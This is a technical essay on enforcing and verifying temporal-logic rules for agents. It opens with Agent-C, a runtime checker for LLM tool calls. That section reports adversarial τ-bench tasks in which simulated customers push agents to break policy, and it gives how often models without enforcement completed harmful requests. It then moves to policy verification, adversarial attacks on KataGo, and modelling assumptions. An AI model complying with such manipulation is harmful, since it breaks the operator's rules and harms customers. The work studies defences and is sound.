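A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order or issues a refund. Many rules for such agents concern the sequence of calls, for example "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules while the model writes a tool call. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the list of earlier ones and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to try again. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the text when the model is open, but has to request a new call when it is closed.

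The rules correspond to a fragment of first-order LTL over finite traces, without the "next" operator. "First-order" means that a rule can compare data, such as the customer numbers in two calls. Rules can require that one call come before or after another, that all calls of some kind meet a condition, or that a certain call eventually happen. They can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data that the tool's developer makes readable.

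Agent-C handles liveness only when the session ends. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", the agent can put off closing the file for as long as it keeps working, because a later call could still satisfy the rule. If the agent tries to stop with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The theorem on complete sessions covers only sessions that end without an error.

Unlike a safety shield, Agent-C also doesn't compute the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever an adversary does. Suppose the agent must close any file it opens, but closing a file requires a permission that another program may refuse. The solver finds a continuation in which the permission is granted, so Agent-C lets the agent open the file. If the other program then refuses, the agent can't comply. Rules that only forbid calls avoid this problem, since the agent can always comply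 by making no further calls.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules on all tasks and never completed a harmful request. The table gives these rates without enforcement, and task success with and without it, in percent.

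| Model and domain | Rules followed, ordinary tasks | Task success without → with Agent-C | Rules followed, adversarial tasks | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 70.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 78.4 | 2.0 |
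| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 → 35.8 | 84.3 | 5.9 |

(The paper's headline figures for following the rules without enforcement, 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5, combine ordinary and adversarial tasks.)

The scores are perfect because Agent-C, by design, blocks every call that breaks a rule. Task success is a better measure of how much enforcement hurts performance, and it rose in every row. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, enforcement raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

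Less exact enforcement can lower task success. In the same experiments, DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each call, raised Qwen3-32B's rate of following the retail rules from 37.7% to 77.1%, but task success fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result as the "verifier tax". In one study on τ-bench, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey bases this finding on that study alone, and Agent-C's results on the same benchmark show that the tax isn't inevitable.

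Temporal rules can also make an agent more efficient. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works out the grammar of a query language from examples. Rules such as "don't test the same grammar twice on unchanged data", together with a time limit, made it 3.8 times faster without a significant loss of precision, but recall fell from 0.56 to 0.18 for one of the three languages. The program enforces its rules by rejecting a choice and asking again, so, like a safety shield, it can't enforce formulas of the form $GF\,\neg p$, although the paper introduces the approach with one.

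These guarantees cover recorded tool calls, not their effects in the world. Agent-C can require an identity check before a refund, but it can't verify that the person who passed the check is the real customer. It also doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer, and it assumes that no other program changes the stored data.

Someone also has to write the rules correctly, because an agent that always follows a mistranslated rule can still do what the designer meant to forbid. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, the smallest Qwen3 model in the tests performed exactly as well as with the handwritten rules. But Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark for another formal language, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations had the right meaning.

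## Checking a trained policy and the assumptions behind the check

Many trained policies run without a shield, so the designer has to check them before use. If the game is finite, known and small enough, a program can compute a policy's worst-case satisfaction probability exactly. In larger games, the designer relies on test runs against particular opponents. Both kinds of result depend on the model, the labels and the formula being correct.

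### The exact worst case of a fixed policy

As in policy iteration, fixing the agent's policy turns the product game into an MDP for the adversary. An algorithm finds the end components in which the adversary can make the largest recurring colour even, then computes the adversary's highest probability of reaching one. The policy's worst-case satisfaction probability is 1 minus this value. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the product and covers adversaries with any amount of memory. For the charging robot's "go down", the algorithm would return 0 and the adversary policy that alternates between "turn off" and "move".

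The policy can be a neural network, because the program only needs its output in each state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on managing stocks of blood platelets, checks a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The program runs the network in the initial state, adds every state that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state, so it never visits states the policy can't reach. This problem has no opponent, so the result is a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that it satisfies the requirement. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to a language model that picks the actions. With an adversary, the program would also have to follow every adversary action, which can make the set of reachable states much larger.

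Counting how often a policy picks a good action cannot replace this computation. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. In one run, corrections based on a list of optimal actions brought the network to 98.4% agreement with the list, but the policy then broke its safety requirement about fuel reserves. The model checker detected the violation, and one round of its feedback fixed the policy. A few wrong actions are enough to cause a failure if many runs pass through the states where they occur.

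An exact result holds only for the model that the program checked. Gross took six policies written for a vehicle with two transport jobs and checked them on three jobs. Only four still finished with probability one.

If the policy has its own memory, the program must add the memory modes to the state. This is practical for a few modes but usually not for a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of real numbers.

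### Trained attackers

When a game has too many states to list, the designer can freeze the agent's policy and train an attacker against it. Suppose the agent satisfies the formula with probability 0.95 against the trained attacker $\hat\nu$. Then

$$\inf_\nu \Pr\nolimits^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits^{\mu,\hat\nu}(\varphi) = 0.95.$$

The test gives only an upper bound on the worst-case probability, since a stronger attacker may exist. If the attacker fails, the agent may be robust, or the attacker may have trained badly.

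Results in the board game Go show how misleading such a test can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the attackers won more than 97% of the games. They didn't play Go well but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, which human experts could learn to do too.

KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training, and the new networks defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved networks. One of them beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games, using a new trick in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. KataGo's worst-case chance of winning at the search setting used in that test was therefore at most about 9%, and a test against only the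 old attacker would have missed this weakness. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more positions per move.

A lower bound requires an argument that covers every adversary, such as Baier and colleagues' certificates or an exact check on a simplified game, provided the simplification can only help the adversary.

### What a number of test runs can establish

Even against a single attacker, the designer usually has to estimate the satisfaction probability from test runs. If each run violates the formula with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

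$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 runs without a violation, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a more general bound that also works when some runs fail. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured success rate is within

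$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 3,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.5 percentage points, so it is much weaker than the 0.1% bound when there are no violations. If the required probability lies inside the margin, the test is inconclusive. The runs must also be new. A designer who picks the best of many policies and reports its score from the runs used to pick it will tend to overstate its success rate.

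Each of these bounds applies only to the attacker in the test, and testing many attackers gives no bound for an untested one. Suppose a designer tests 20 attackers with 3,000 runs each and sees no violation. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally among the 20 tests gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the violation probability for each attacker, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold.

The length of the runs matters just as much. If a policy has a violation rate of 0.1% per 1,000-step test run, a robot that works for a million steps goes through the equivalent of 1,000 runs. If the risk stays the same throughout, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$. No finite run can settle whether $GF\,\text{charging}$ holds, so the designer has to count something other than violations, as in the robot-arm experiment.

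Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, exported their learned policies to the model checker PRISM instead of relying on test runs, because a proposition can hold in every sampled state even though "always" is false with probability one. Their learning method has a convergence theorem, but after 5,000 training episodes on small random games, the average errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.54. PRISM couldn't handle the largest games they had designed the method for.

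### Training against learned opponents

In *STLGame*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train policies against learned opponents. They specify tasks in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but puts time limits on its operators and describes real-valued signals such as positions. An STL formula gives each run a score, called its robustness, which is negative if the run violates the formula. For "stay at least one metre away for 50 steps", the robustness is the smallest distance during those steps minus one metre.

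Training uses fictitious self-play. In each round, the agent learns a best response to the opponent's average policy so far, and the opponent does the same against the agent. To follow its average policy, a player picks one of its earlier responses at random at the start of each run. In two-player games with opposed goals, this process converges to a pair of worst-case policies if the responses become accurate enough. The robustness score is differentiable, so the players can learn their responses using its gradient. PPO, which used only the score at the end of each run, failed to learn good responses with the same amount of simulation.

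The experiments used simulated cars and drones, with formulas covering 50 steps. The researchers collected strong opponent policies and divided them into two groups. They compared the self-play policy with one trained only against the average of the first group, the "seen" opponents. The table shows how often each policy satisfied its formula.

| Task and policy | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
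|---|---|---|
| Cars, self-play | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Cars, trained on seen opponents | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| Drones, self-play | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| Drones, trained on seen opponents | 96.0% | 0.0% |

Against familiar opponents, self-play cost the agent about one percentage point. Against unfamiliar ones, the specialised drone policy failed every time.

The 88% is not a worst-case probability, because the unseen opponents came from an existing collection and an attacker trained specifically against the final policy might do better. Yang, Zheng and colleagues measure how much each player could gain by switching to a better response, and they find almost nothing. But they use the best response found by their own training method, which can miss stronger attacks. They also note that starting positions strongly affect the success rates, and they excluded positions that clearly favoured one side.

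Self-play also maximises average robustness, not the probability of satisfying the formula. As with Manganaris and colleagues' safety score, the average can be high even when some runs violate the formula.

### What the check takes for granted

Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the result a lot. Suppose a robot keeps trying to cross a road. In the model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and leads to an accident with probability 0.001, and otherwise the robot tries again. An exact check gives a success probability of 0.5. If the true accident probability is 0.003, the robot succeeds with probability only $0.001/0.004 = 0.25$.

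The designer can instead give a range for each probability and compute the worst case over those ranges. If the crossing probability is between 0.001 and 0.002 and the accident probability is between 0.001 and 0.003, the guarantee is 0.25. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for such models.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of uncertainty is equivalent to having an adversary. After the agent picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities from the permitted set. The opponent only needs the corners of the set, such as the four combinations of extreme values for the road, because mixing them at random produces everything in between. The translation also works in the other direction,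 so an MDP with uncertain probabilities is as hard to solve as a turn-based stochastic game, and the quasipolynomial algorithm from October 2026 should apply to it too. The opponent may choose new probabilities at every step, which can make the guarantee too pessimistic if the true ones never change.

A check also covers only the actions that the model allows the adversary. For example, the charging robot's guarantee of 0.1 depends on the adversary being unable to move the robot once it is stuck at the charger. If a real opponent can pull the robot free, the guarantee drops to 0, even though the check was computed correctly. Allowing the adversary too many actions is safer but can lead the designer to reject a good policy.

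Wrong labels can make a policy appear to satisfy a formula that it violates. Suppose the robot that must keep returning to rooms A and B has a sensor that already reports "room A" at the open door. The automaton then switches to "waiting for B", and the robot turns around without entering. The automaton records infinitely many completed rounds, although the robot never visits room A. A check that uses the sensor's labels therefore gives a probability of 1 for satisfying the formula, when the true probability is 0.

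To detect such errors, the model has to separate what is true from what the robot perceives. A second paper titled *COOL-MC* (2026), on bridge maintenance, does this for the policy's inputs. The policy chooses its action from observed features, which may be wrong, and the true state determines what happens next. For the two rooms, the designer would also need two copies of the automaton, one that reads the sensor's labels for the policy and one that reads the true labels for the check.

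Finally, the formula may not express what the designer intended. *STLGame* says that the car must always keep a safe distance from its opponent, but in the printed formula the distance condition stands outside the "always" operator, so it applies only at the first step. A car that starts at a safe distance and hits its opponent ten steps later could still satisfy the formula. The paper's drone formula places the brackets correctly. A model checker would not report the mistake, because it checks the policy against the formula as written. Designers can catch such mistakes by evaluating the formula on a few runs they have already judged by hand.

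A formula can also be correct but incomplete. LTL doesn't reward speed, for example, so Hammond and colleagues have their agents learn a second value that favours fast policies and use it only to break ties.

### When the players can't see the full state

The exact check assumes that the agent observes the state of the game. In practice, a robot may have only a noisy camera image, and its opponent may also have limited information. In *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019) study this case for games with simultaneous moves. They give each player a finite-state controller, a finite-memory policy that receives observations instead of the game state and randomly draws both its action and its next internal state.

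Fixing both controllers gives a Markov chain. In the paper's example, a six-cell grid with two automaton states, two agent modes and one adversary mode gives a chain with 24 states.

The algorithm searches for suitable controllers by removing agent moves that could lead to a bad state under some adversary action. Each pair of controllers it returns has a nonzero probability of satisfying the formula, but that probability may be small. The algorithm can also miss solutions. In the example, it may report that none exists even though some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every safe cell.

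The paper assumes that the designer knows how many modes the adversary has. Underestimating this number by even one can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a courier alternates between the left and right doors each night, and an attacker guards one door each night without seeing which one the courier uses. An attacker with one mode must guard the left door with the same probability every night, so with probability one it guards the wrong door infinitely often and the courier delivers infinitely often. An attacker with two modes can alternate in step with the courier and block every delivery. If the courier instead chooses a door by coin toss each night, it delivers infinitely often with probability one, whatever the attacker remembers.

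With no limit on the agent's memory, finding a good policy can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Latha and colleagues use their equivalence to apply known results about games with hidden information to models with uncertain probabilities. In their table, the "environment" is the opponent that picks those probabilities, and the running times are for a model that already includes the automaton. EXPTIME-complete problems can take exponential time.

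| What the agent must achieve | Both players see the state | Only the environment sees it | Neither sees it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any LTL formula, surely | in NP and coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Avoid bad states, almost surely | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a target, almost surely | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Visit a target infinitely often, almost surely | quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
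| Visit bad states only finitely often, almost surely | quadratic time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reach a target with probability as close to 1 as desired | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Avoid bad states with at least a given probability | in NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

Hidden information therefore matters most when the designer asks for a probability such as 0.9. In that case, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy with that guarantee exists, even for simple safety tasks.

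Checking an existing policy is much easier. If the policy has finitely many modes, the designer can assume that the adversary sees the state and the current mode, and solve the adversary's MDP as before. If the real adversary sees less, the true worst case is no worse than the computed one. For the courier who alternates doors, this method gives 0, and an attacker with two modes achieves that value.

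### Opponents with goals of their own

Other agents often have their own tasks and no interest in making the formula fail. Suppose two robots each choose between a heavy crate and a light one. A robot that picks the heavy crate delivers it with probability 1 if the other robot helps and 0 otherwise. A robot that picks the light crate delivers it with probability 0.6, whatever the other does. The worst-case policy is to take the light crate, which lowers the probability of success by 0.4 if the other robot would have helped.

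Both robots choosing the heavy crate is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Both choosing the light crate is also an equilibrium. A robot that goes for the heavy crate while its partner goes for the light one is certain to fail. The heavy crate is the better choice only if the partner picks it with probability above 0.6.

Adalat and colleagues train several agents together and look for equilibria in which a chosen agent meets its own probability threshold. The formulas apply to finite runs. In their Stag Hunt game, a repeated version of the crate problem, an agent succeeds only if both players start to cooperate and keep doing so. A hostile partner can always prevent that, so a worst-case method gives every policy the same success probability, 0. The jointly trained agents reached an estimated success rate of 1.000, with a confidence interval from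 0.957 to 1.

That rate holds only with the partner from training. To test whether the partner would have a reason to change, the researchers freeze all agents but one, train that agent further, and measure its gain, then repeat this for each agent and add up the gains. The total was 0.000 for Stag Hunt but 0.206 for a harvesting game, well above their tolerance of 0.05. The harvesting agent's success rate of 0.817 was inconclusive because the interval began at 0.774, below the required 0.8. Limited training can miss a profitable change just as it can miss an attack, so a low total doesn't prove that the agents are in equilibrium. The convergence theorem covers only Nash-Q, a table-based learning method that timed out after 96 hours on every game except Stag Hunt.

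Even an exact equilibrium doesn't protect an agent from a partner whose own goal is satisfied whatever that partner does. Such a partner can ruin the agent's chances without hurting its own.

An equilibrium doesn't help when the players' interests are opposed. In a pursuit game, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but the highest probability it could guarantee was about 0.13. In any equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05, the guard's probability is at most about 0.18, because otherwise the intruder could gain more than 0.05 by switching to its own worst-case policy. More training can't make the guard meet the requirement, so the designer has to change either the game or the requirement.

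Hammond and colleagues study a fully cooperative team that maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying several formulas. If each agent learns only its own part of the policy, the team may settle on an equilibrium that no agent can improve alone, like the one with two light crates. Under fairly strong technical conditions, the method converges to approximately the best joint policy when every agent learns the whole team's policy and the agents share a source of randomness. Neither approach protects the team if an attacker takes over one of its members.

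Maximizing a weighted sum can also leave one formula with too low a probability of being satisfied. With equal weights, probabilities of 1 and 0.5 score higher than 0.7 and 0.7, even if the designer needs at least 0.6 for both. Adalat and colleagues' version of Nash-Q has the same problem because it selects the equilibrium with the highest total.

An opponent may also be hostile in a game where the agent has several goals and no complete ranking of them. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that prefers delivering package 1, or both packages 2 and 3, to delivering only package 2 or only package 3. The designer hasn't said whether delivering package 1 is better than delivering packages 2 and 3 together. A second drone has exactly the opposite preferences.

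The method gives rank 0 to all outcomes that no other outcome beats, removes them, gives rank 1 to the unbeaten outcomes among the rest, and so on. It then finds the lowest rank that the agent can secure with probability one. On a five-by-five grid, the first drone could secure rank 0 from some starting cells, but from others the second drone could prevent every delivery.

Kulkarni and colleagues also claim that two players using such policies are in a Nash equilibrium, provided each judges a policy by its worst possible outcome. Their proof assumes that the two players' ranks for an outcome always add up to the same number. This is false if, for example, the agent prefers outcome a to b and b to c, but can't compare d with any of them. Both players then give d rank 0, so its ranks add up to 0, while those of a, b and c each add up to 2. The rank the agent secures doesn't depend on this assumption,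 but the equilibrium claim needs a different proof or an extra condition.
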